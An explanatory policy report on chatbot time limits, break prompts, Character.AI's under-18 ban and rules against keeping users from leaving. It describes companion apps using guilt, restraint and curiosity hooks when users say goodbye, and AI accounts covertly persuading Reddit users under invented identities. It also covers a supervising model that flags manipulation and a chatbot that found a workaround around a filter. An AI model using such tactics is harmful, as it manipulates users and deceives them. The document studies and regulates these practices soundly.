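A break prompt suggests a pause after a long chatbot session, while a time limit ends the session or the day's use. Both are meant only to interrupt use, unlike reminders that a chatbot is not human, which are meant to change how people see it.

Evidence from phones and video apps suggests that most people keep going after a prompt they can dismiss, while limits they set themselves moderately reduce use. It is less clear that spending less time with a chatbot leaves people better off.

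### Who decides when to stop

| Control | Who sets it | What happens when time is up | Common ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break prompt | Provider | A notice appears, and the user can close it | One click |
| Self-chosen limit | User | The app locks, sometimes with an option to continue after a delay | Raising the limit, using another device |
| Imposed cap | Provider or government | The service stops | A false age, someone else's account, another app |

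A break prompt makes users decide whether to stop at the moment when they may least want to. Setting their own limit lets them decide earlier, when they are calmer, which helps people who want to use an app less but fail to. Self-chosen limits do nothing for people who never set one. An imposed cap covers those people too, but a cap for minors requires the provider to know which users are minors.

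Most participants in the British advice trial said they followed advice from a 20-minute conversation. An agent that influences people this quickly would finish long before any time limit took effect. Time controls are therefore better suited to agents that maximise engagement than to those that promote a product or belief.

### Character.AI's daily limit and ban for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and "ramp down" that limit over the following weeks, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the announcement followed a growing number of lawsuits by families. Teenagers could still use Stories, a feature in which they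 make choices in guided fiction instead of writing freely to a character.

The two-hour limit lasted less than four weeks, so it provides little evidence about what a permanent limit would do. It may also have affected only a minority of users, because at most 30% of respondents in the survey of Character.AI users described above averaged more than two hours a day. Teenagers may use the app more than the survey respondents did. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, cites reports of teenagers using it for up to seven hours a day.

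To enforce the ban, the company introduced a model that estimates users' ages partly from the characters they chat with, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a repost of an article from The Verge. If the model predicts that a user is under 18, the account immediately moves to the restricted version. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, and may have to show government ID if the selfie is inconclusive, PiunikaWeb reports.

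This system requires proof of age only from users it flags as possible minors, so a teenager it misclassifies as an adult keeps full access. The campaign group ParentsTogether complained that Character.AI did not verify the ages of people opening new adult accounts, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false birth date. A stricter check would catch more of these teenagers but would also require more adults to hand over a photo or ID to use an app where they discuss private matters.

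State attorneys general raised the same problem in an October 2026 court filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they objected that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it does not apply to Stories. The filing cites company records showing 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which 2.1 million, or about 10%, had a declared age under 18. The attorneys general think the company also misclassified many minors as adults.

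There appear to be no published figures on how many teenagers evaded the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the evidence that young people still get access as anecdotal. Part of that evidence is the conversations and characters they share on TikTok. The ban could still have reduced teenagers' use considerably if most of them did not try to evade it.

### Distress, relief and moving to other apps

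Teenagers' accounts of losing access to chatbots describe both distress and relief. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* reports that another had used the app for comfort when unable to talk to friends or a therapist. But in aggregoctt's *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, a user who identified as a teenager was angry about the ban but also happy that "my addiction might be over finally".

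These reactions come from people who chose to post or talk to a reporter, so they can't show how common either response was. They also describe only the first days or weeks. A teenager who grieves for a chatbot may feel better a few months later, and one who welcomes the ban may soon move to another app.

Even short-lived distress could be dangerous for some users. Before the ban took effect, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley warned that young people might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost access, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, wanted time to adjust and alternatives. Some supported stronger protection for minors but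 thought abrupt, total restrictions removed something that helped them cope.

A ban by one company may also send users to its competitors. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of romantic relationships with AI. When companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika seemed to tighten their rules on sexual or violent role-play, users recommended alternatives with looser moderation. Several left an app without giving up AI companions. These posts were about moderation rather than time limits or the under-18 ban, but teenagers who lost access could also switch to an app with fewer protections.

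A law that covered every companion app would make it harder to switch apps, but it would depend on the same kind of age check. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that blanket bans and age verification were ineffective on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls can preserve helpful uses, but they protect only children whose parents know about the app and turn the controls on.

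Character.AI adopted its ban voluntarily, so a buyer of the company could reverse it. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an auction that included users' chats was due on 1 December 2026. To guard against a reversal, the attorneys general want any buyer to restrict open-ended chat for minors and to use age checks that do not rely only on the birth date a user enters, according to Bot Mutiny.

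### Break prompts in ChatGPT and in China

OpenAI took a much milder approach with ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced "gentle reminders" during long sessions. A pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can close it and keep chatting. The announcement does not specify how long a session must last before the pop-up appears, and there appears to be no published figure for how many users stop when they see it.

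China requires a similar prompt by law. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. After two hours of continuous use, a provider would have to show a pop-up reminding the user to take a break. The final rules, called the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 July 2026 and keep the two-hour reminder. Unlike California's, it applies to adults as well as children. Users can continue using the service after seeing it.

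The most specific figures on such prompts come from the video app TikTok, which in 2023 introduced a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could continue past it by entering a passcode. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege*, reported on internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. In TikTok's tests, the tool reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. If a chatbot prompt had the same proportional effect on someone who chats for three hours a day, it would reduce their use by about two and a half minutes.

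According to the same documents, TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent on the app. TikTok responded that the lawsuit quoted its documents selectively. The figures come from one company's tests of a video feed. A chatbot prompt could work better, because someone using ChatGPT for a task may be close to finishing when the prompt appears, whereas a video feed never ends. Still, TikTok's tests show that a company can introduce a time limit that barely changes how long people use its app.

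### Limits that people set for themselves

Self-chosen limits did better in a randomised trial on phones. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their use. Some participants could also use it to set a daily limit for each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so participants could not raise it when they ran out of time. Some could postpone the lockout after a wait, and the researchers randomly varied its length.

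Giving people access to optional time limits reduced their average time on social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This average includes people who set no limits, and participants received no money for using their phones less. People with access to the limits also reported fewer signs of phone addiction in surveys.

In a separate part of the trial, researchers paid people for 20 days to use these apps less. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that heavy use is partly a habit, and that a temporary reduction can weaken it. Allcott and colleagues estimate from an economic model that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

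If chatbot use has similar causes, a lock that users set in advance should reduce it more than a pop-up would. But someone who values a companion chatbot as a friend may not want to use it less, whereas people who scroll through videos often wish they had stopped sooner. An engagement-maximising agent could also discourage people from setting a limit, or urge them to raise it. A limit in the phone's settings would avoid part of this problem, because the chatbot's provider would not control it.

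### China's cap on video games

An imposed cap applies whether or not the user wants it, but China's experience with video games shows that it can be hard to enforce. From late 2019, the government limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared play before and after the rules, using data that covered 2.4 billion accounts in China and just over 7 billion hours of play.

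Zendle and colleagues looked at heavy gaming, meaning more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. No child who obeyed the cap could play that much. After the rules took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.139 to 1.141. The researchers found no sign of the reduction the government wanted, but they do not conclude that the rules increased gaming, because they had decided in advance that a change this small would not be practically meaningful.

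The study has two main weaknesses. The data did not include players' ages, so steady or rising play among adults could have hidden a fall in heavy play among children. The study also had no comparison group without the rules, so other changes at the time could have affected the result. Some game companies may not have applied the cap, and some children may have played on an adult's account. The study could not distinguish between these explanations, but the first would call for inspections and fines, and the second for better identity checks.

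A time limit on chatbot use would face both problems. China later tightened the gaming rules to allow only one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, but the study does not cover that change.

### Does less time mean less harm?

Even a limit that people obey helps only if the time they spend with a chatbot is harming them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of time spent with ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The results are easy to misread on whether time spent with the chatbot causes harm.

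The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). This gave nine groups of about 109 people each. In the revised version of the paper, neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

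People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are becoming lonelier may use the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this can't rule out the second explanation. Someone might go through a break-up in the second week, for example, and feel lonelier and chat more because of it. In that case, a time limit would reduce the chatting without making the person less lonely.

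The trial also had no group that avoided chatbots, so its randomised results cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Three researchers made this comparison in an experiment in France. They followed 12,365 adults for 28 days and assigned half to have personal conversations with AI chatbots, while the others carried on as usual. The research network CESifo published the working paper in 2026, and *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) summarises the results.

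Participants enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and had more symptoms of depression. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups, these differences are much stronger evidence of harm than the correlation in the ChatGPT trial.

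Osmonbekov does not report effect sizes, and in an experiment this big they could be very small. In a simple comparison of two groups of about 6,180 people, the standard error is √(2 ÷ 6,180), or 0.018 standard deviations. Any difference above about 0.035 standard deviations (1.96 × 0.018) would be statistically significant, though few people would notice a change that small in their own lives. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.29 standard deviations for the 183-person Replika trial, so that trial could easily have missed an effect that the French experiment would detect.

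The French results support time limits if the harm came from displacement, meaning that people chatted with AI instead of seeing friends. The increase in meals eaten alone fits this explanation. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested another possibility to Osmonbekov: some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. If so, a shorter conversation could still do harm, because what the chatbot says matters as well as how long people use it.

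Cutting existing chatbot use may also have a different effect from adding new use. The French participants started conversations because researchers asked them to, whereas a limit would mostly affect people who already chat a lot, some of whom may have few other people to talk to. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. But in another study, first-year students who texted daily with a chatbot designed as an ideal friend became no less lonely, while those paired with a random peer became less lonely. A limit may therefore help people who would spend the time with friends, but take something useful from people who would spend it alone.

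A direct test would randomly assign heavy chatbot users to a daily cap or no cap. It would need to record their use of other apps and measure their loneliness again some weeks later. No published trial appears to have done this.

### Small obstacles in every exchange

A different approach slows down each exchange with an obstacle instead of limiting the total time. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six such obstacles on 24 people. Each person wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each obstacle. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The average with the ordinary chatbot was 2.0.

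| Obstacle | Increase in ownership rating |
|---|---|
| The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Each reply is one sentence long | 1.38 |
| Replies disappear after 15 seconds until the user slides a timer | 1.21 |
| Users write their own tentative answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
| Users hold down four keys to read a reply | 1.00 |

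All six obstacles increased people's sense of ownership, but also the workload and the time needed. People took 3.15 minutes on average to write the paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the 20-word minimum. Writing without AI was faster on average than using the chatbot with any of the obstacles, and it gave people the strongest sense of ownership.

Every obstacle except writing a tentative answer first significantly improved people's memory of what they had written. That one may have failed because the chatbot then supplied polished text that people could copy. The average recall score was 0.38 out of 1 with the ordinary chatbot, and 0.40 higher when the chatbot only asked questions.

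Some obstacles led people to interact with the chatbot more. When it gave one-sentence replies, people sent an average of 6.0 prompts per task, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary chatbot. The two obstacles that made replies harder to read did not increase the number of prompts, and one participant gave up on the hidden replies and "just wrote it myself". Those two might be better at discouraging use, but participants complained that they had to focus on recovering the text instead of on their ideas. Chen and Gero also considered making people wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because it seemed punitive in a short exchange. They think such delays may suit apps that people want to use less.

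People found ways around these obstacles too. One participant met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had already written. Users of a companion app may badly want the next reply, which would give them even more reason to do this.

The experiment tested writing with a chatbot that had no hidden aim, so it does not show whether obstacles protect people from manipulation. A stronger sense of ownership might make manipulation harder to spot if people come to see a conclusion the agent steered them towards as their own. The Watchdog experiment comes closest to testing whether effort protects people from manipulation. In that experiment, the warning that required a written reply did no better than the one people could dismiss.

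## Rules against keeping users from leaving a conversation

Time limits and break prompts are for people who would rather keep chatting. Rules against keeping users from leaving apply when a user has decided to stop and the chatbot tries to keep them talking. These rules don't require deciding how much chatbot use is too much, because the user has already said they want to stop.

Experiments show that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting, usually for about a minute or less. Simple software could block many of these replies, but the new state laws protect only minors and may not cover the tactic that works best.

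### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) tested how six apps reply to farewells, collecting 200 replies from each. In each test, they sent the chatbot four ordinary messages and then a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app's memory of earlier tests could not affect the result. They call these "real farewells" in their abstract, but they staged them rather than taking them from customers' chats.

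Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which its developers designed for mental health and wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, showing that a companion chatbot can respond without manipulation when users try to leave.

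The manipulation appeared after only four exchanges, so it seems to be part of how these apps normally behave rather than developing over a long relationship. The audit could not show whether the behavior came from training, developers' instructions or some other source.

### How long people stayed

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye. Each person received a randomly chosen reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

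| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out: wants to say "one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond: complains about not getting an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
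| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | – | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used two tactics. The experiment did not include a reply that ignored the goodbye.

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation significantly longer than the neutral one, and the strongest tactic added 82 seconds. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. It is so large partly because people who got the neutral farewell wrote almost nothing.

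Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the typical effect. If each tactic adds as much time on a real app as it did in the experiment, a manipulative reply adds about 40 seconds. The average over all goodbyes on the five apps that used such replies is about 15 seconds.

Real users could react differently. The participants had known the chatbot for 15 minutes and left because the researchers told them to. Someone with a reason of their own to leave would probably go sooner, while someone who has confided in a chatbot for months might find a plea much harder to refuse. The experiment also doesn't show whether such replies bring people back more often.

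### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt, and how much they had wanted to continue for enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" message. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because they sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

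De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One reassured the chatbot with "You take care of yourself too." People seem to say goodbye to software as politely as they would to a person, which gives the software another turn to keep them in the conversation.

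Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" message with a neutral farewell after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. The message raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and barely changed enjoyment. It worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, so a cap on session length would not prevent the effect.

The chatbot in the experiment sent this message whether or not it had anything to add, so it seems fair to call the message manipulative, even though people often do remember one more thing as a friend is leaving.

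Even without regulation, customers may stop using apps that rely on the cruder tactics. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 74 out of 100 after restraint and 70 after emotional neglect, compared with 46 after a neutral farewell. The "one more thing" message averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell. A company that tracks cancellations therefore has a reason to remove restraint and emotional neglect but keep the "one more thing" message, which keeps people in the conversation longest.

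De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind. But in the experiment, readers did rate the message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell when asked, yet this did not put them off the app. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, De Freitas adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive a manipulative intent, so a warning might help those who would otherwise miss that intent.

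### What software could do at the moment of goodbye

Several rule constraints could apply here, and they differ in how much the software has to understand.

| Rule | What the software must recognise |
|---|---|
| An exit button closes the chat without a final reply | A click |
| The chatbot sends nothing more until the user writes again | Who wrote last |
| The app answers every goodbye with a fixed, neutral farewell | That the user is saying goodbye |
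| The app ends the session after a goodbye | That the user is saying goodbye |
| A second model blocks or rewrites manipulative replies | What the chatbot's reply means |

A rule requiring an exit button is the easiest to enforce, but the button's design matters. Participants in the main experiment had a prominent "End Conversation" button, and many still stayed. The button appeared only after the chatbot's reply, and a pop-up then asked whether they were sure. A better button would be visible throughout and close the chat before the chatbot could answer. It would still not help people who type a goodbye instead of clicking.

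For them, the app could send a fixed farewell. The experiment effectively tested this rule, because its neutral condition used a fixed message. Replacing the "one more thing" reply with that message would reduce the average time people stay from 98 seconds to 16.

The software would sometimes misread the user. "I said goodbye to my father today" calls for sympathy, and a stock farewell would be jarring. Ending the session would be worse, especially if the user's "goodbye" were a sign of suicidal thoughts. The app should therefore check for a crisis before applying any such rule. The rule would also miss many departures, since only about a quarter of the users in a preliminary study of three apps said goodbye.

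### SHIELD, a second model that checks replies

A supervising model could catch manipulation that a fixed rule misses. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) built one called SHIELD, described in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*. It is an ordinary language model instructed to look for five problems: excessive attachment, boundary violations, harmful role-play, manipulative attempts to prolong a conversation, and encouragement to withdraw from other people. If SHIELD finds one, it adds a warning to the chatbot's reply.

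The researchers wrote 100 test prompts with the help of language models and sent them to five chatbots, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the 498 usable replies (12.9%) concerning. SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64 and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 acceptable replies it checked.

Ben-Zion and colleagues describe this as a reduction in concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. The 5.2% figure excludes every flagged reply. That would be accurate for a system that blocked flagged replies, but nobody measured whether people would ignore a warning.

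Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that the tests also used synthetic conversations with a single message and reply, and that no users took part. The tests therefore could not show whether SHIELD detects pressure that builds up over many turns. Only 18 of the 100 prompts concerned manipulative attempts to prolong a conversation. The results also depended on the supervising model, and one candidate, Llama Guard 4, detected nothing.

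Such a supervisor may work better on replies to farewells than in ordinary conversation. In the audit, 374 of every 1,000 replies to a farewell were manipulative, so a smaller share of its flags would be wrong. If SHIELD were as accurate on these replies as in its own tests, it would catch about 222 of the 374 and wrongly flag about 32 of the other 626. A wrong flag would also do little harm if the app only replaced the reply with a neutral goodbye.

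### Chatbots that send the first message

A chatbot can also try to bring someone back after they have left. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on documents about a Meta project to let chatbots made in its AI Studio message users first. The stated aims included improving "re-engagement and user retention", according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

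Under the documents' rules, a chatbot may message a user first only if the user has sent at least five messages within 14 days, and it may send only one follow-up, The Decoder reports. If the user doesn't answer, the chatbot has to stop, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

A software counter can enforce these limits, which should prevent repeated nagging. But the five-message threshold sends the follow-ups to people who already use the chatbot, who may be the easiest to draw back in. If the limit applies to each chatbot separately, someone who talks to ten of them could receive ten messages.

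A Meta spokesperson said the follow-up feature was in testing, according to DIGITIMES. There appear to be no published figures on how many people return after a follow-up or how the limits change that number. A useful trial would compare one follow-up with none and record whether people were glad to hear from the chatbot.

### What the law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

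De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques. The harm requirement is harder to meet, because a regulator would struggle to show that 82 extra seconds of chat cause significant harm. Months of such pressure on a dependent user might.

Washington and Oregon have passed narrower rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Neither requires proof of significant harm. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) tells operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or when the chatbot is directed at minors. Its examples include:

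- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- prompting the user to return for emotional support
- praising the user excessively to prolong use
- discouraging breaks

Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* likewise targets simulated distress and attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy when a user says goodbye, as well as rewards meant to maximise how long a user stays. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Oregon's rules apply when an operator has reason to believe a user is a minor, even if it doesn't know. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, according to JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI*.

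Both new laws clearly describe emotional neglect, the tactic that added the least time in the experiment. They less clearly cover a message such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," which doesn't simulate distress or arouse guilt. Washington's list is not exhaustive, so a court could still treat that message as a manipulative technique, but an operator could argue that it is harmless. Naming the tactic in the law would make clear that it is covered.

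The laws also leave out adults, although the experiments measured the effect on adults. JCOTS proposes a broader rule for Virginia, a "friction-free exit" for users of all ages. It would prohibit designs that make ending a chat or deleting an account harder than staying. The proposal would also cover manipulation outside the conversation. Character.AI shows people who try to delete their account a pop-up warning that they will lose "the love we shared", according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*. Oregon's rule addresses messages that the AI companion generates, so it may not cover that pop-up.

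Companies may challenge such laws on free-speech grounds. JCOTS notes an ongoing debate about whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Requiring an exit button might be easier to defend than banning certain sentences, since it doesn't restrict what the chatbot can say.

### How a regulator could test compliance

The audit by De Freitas and colleagues could serve as a compliance test with few changes. Inspectors would open accounts, chat briefly, say goodbye and record the replies. To check compliance with the Washington and Oregon laws, they would have to register as minors. They would also need to test many characters and hold some long conversations, because an app could pressure attached users to stay without doing the same to new ones.

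Rarer violations take more tests to find. If an app sends a prohibited reply to 1% of goodbyes, 200 tests have a 13% chance of missing the problem (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13), and 300 tests have a 5% chance.

Someone still has to judge whether replies are manipulative, but this may be easier when a user says goodbye than at other points in a conversation. The audit's two coders agreed almost perfectly, with reliability scores of 0.91 to 1 for each app. The researchers who labelled DISARM's replies looked for manipulation throughout a conversation and agreed far less often. The audit's coders had developed the categories themselves, so outside inspectors might agree less.

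A few bad replies would not necessarily break the law, because both states require "reasonable measures" rather than perfect results. Inspectors could ask what the operator tested and how it responded to failures, and request records of how long users stay after saying goodbye. An unusually long average would suggest a problem even if the chatbot used a tactic that nobody had listed.

### Whether the pressure would move to earlier turns

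If an engagement-maximising agent can't keep users from leaving once they say goodbye, it might try harder to delay the goodbye. JCOTS lists follow-up questions, suggested next steps and "teasers" that arouse curiosity among the features that already prolong conversations.

The simulation by Williams and colleagues gives some support to this objection. When a filter stopped their chatbot from learning to confirm false bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. No one appears to have studied whether a rule on farewells has a similar effect.

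The two cases differ in an important way. Confirming a false booking and talking the user out of it were alternative ways to avoid the same bad rating, so blocking one made the other more useful. Time on an app is a sum:

total time = time before the goodbye + time after the goodbye

Training that rewards total conversation time already encourages the agent to delay the user's goodbye. A rule that stops the agent from gaining time after the goodbye does not by itself make that delay more rewarding. Users could still face more pressure earlier in the conversation if the company redesigned that part to try to recover the lost time. The same could happen if users tolerate only a limited amount of manipulation, because a gentler goodbye would leave room for more pressure beforehand.

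Even then, the rule would protect people who had decided to leave. It would also reduce total use unless the new pressure made up for all the lost time. An operator could test this by applying the rule to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' total time and time after saying goodbye.

Banning the earlier tactics outright would be harder to justify, because the user has not yet asked to leave and a follow-up question can help them learn to use a chatbot or find information they need. JCOTS suggests keeping such questions off unless the user turns them on, which would limit some of the earlier pressure without requiring anyone to judge each message.

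## Marks, posting limits and bot rules on open platforms

The provider of a companion app controls both the chatbot and the interface, so it can apply a rule to every goodbye. On an open platform such as a forum or a wiki, other people run the agents, and the platform sees only their accounts. The platform can label accounts as automated or cap how often they post, but it first has to find out which accounts are run by agents. To limit an operator's total output, it also has to know which accounts that operator controls.

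Reddit, Wikipedia and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, handle bots differently. Wikipedia has the most complete system because it requires operators to get approval before running a bot.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

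Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software chose posts that a language model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. In the third condition, the researchers used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

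The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. The winning reply was posted after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, from an account that appeared to belong to an ordinary person.

Many of these accounts had invented life stories. *META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

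### How persuasive the accounts were

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on the forum's style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Personalised and generic comments had almost the same results, so profiling the posters made little or no difference.

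The comparison between AI and human commenters is less reliable than the comparison between the AI conditions, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI. They also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because the posters later deleted them. The exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the AI and human success rates. If the three AI groups were about the same size, the AI earned about 70 deltas on the remaining 478 posts. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its success rate would have been 6.6% (70 divided by 1,061), more than twice the human rate.

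Alpert and Adams (2025) also note in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* that some of the posters may themselves have been bots. A delta also shows only that a poster publicly said an argument had some effect, not whether they still held the new view a week later.

A more recent field experiment found a much weaker effect of covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), some participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

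The difference may be due to what the agents had to hide. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment had to hide that it was trying to persuade people, so it had few chances to persuade them. Posters on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts could argue forcefully and had to hide only that they were AI. If this explanation is right, covert agents are a bigger problem in places where people expect strangers to argue with them.

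### What a bot label might have changed

An AI label on an account does little to weaken a written argument, but it would have let readers know that the bots' claims about their own lives were false. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to analyse 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or a traumatic experience.

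About three quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research, and the label would have done less to weaken those appeals. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules are not enough and want independent audits of how AI systems establish credibility.

More basically, the accounts would have had no label. The researchers had already broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and they told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

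### How many accounts Reddit detected

Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a 404 Media article reposted by Administrata. A shadowban hides an account's posts from others without telling its owner. The other 13 accounts were still active when the moderators announced the experiment. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

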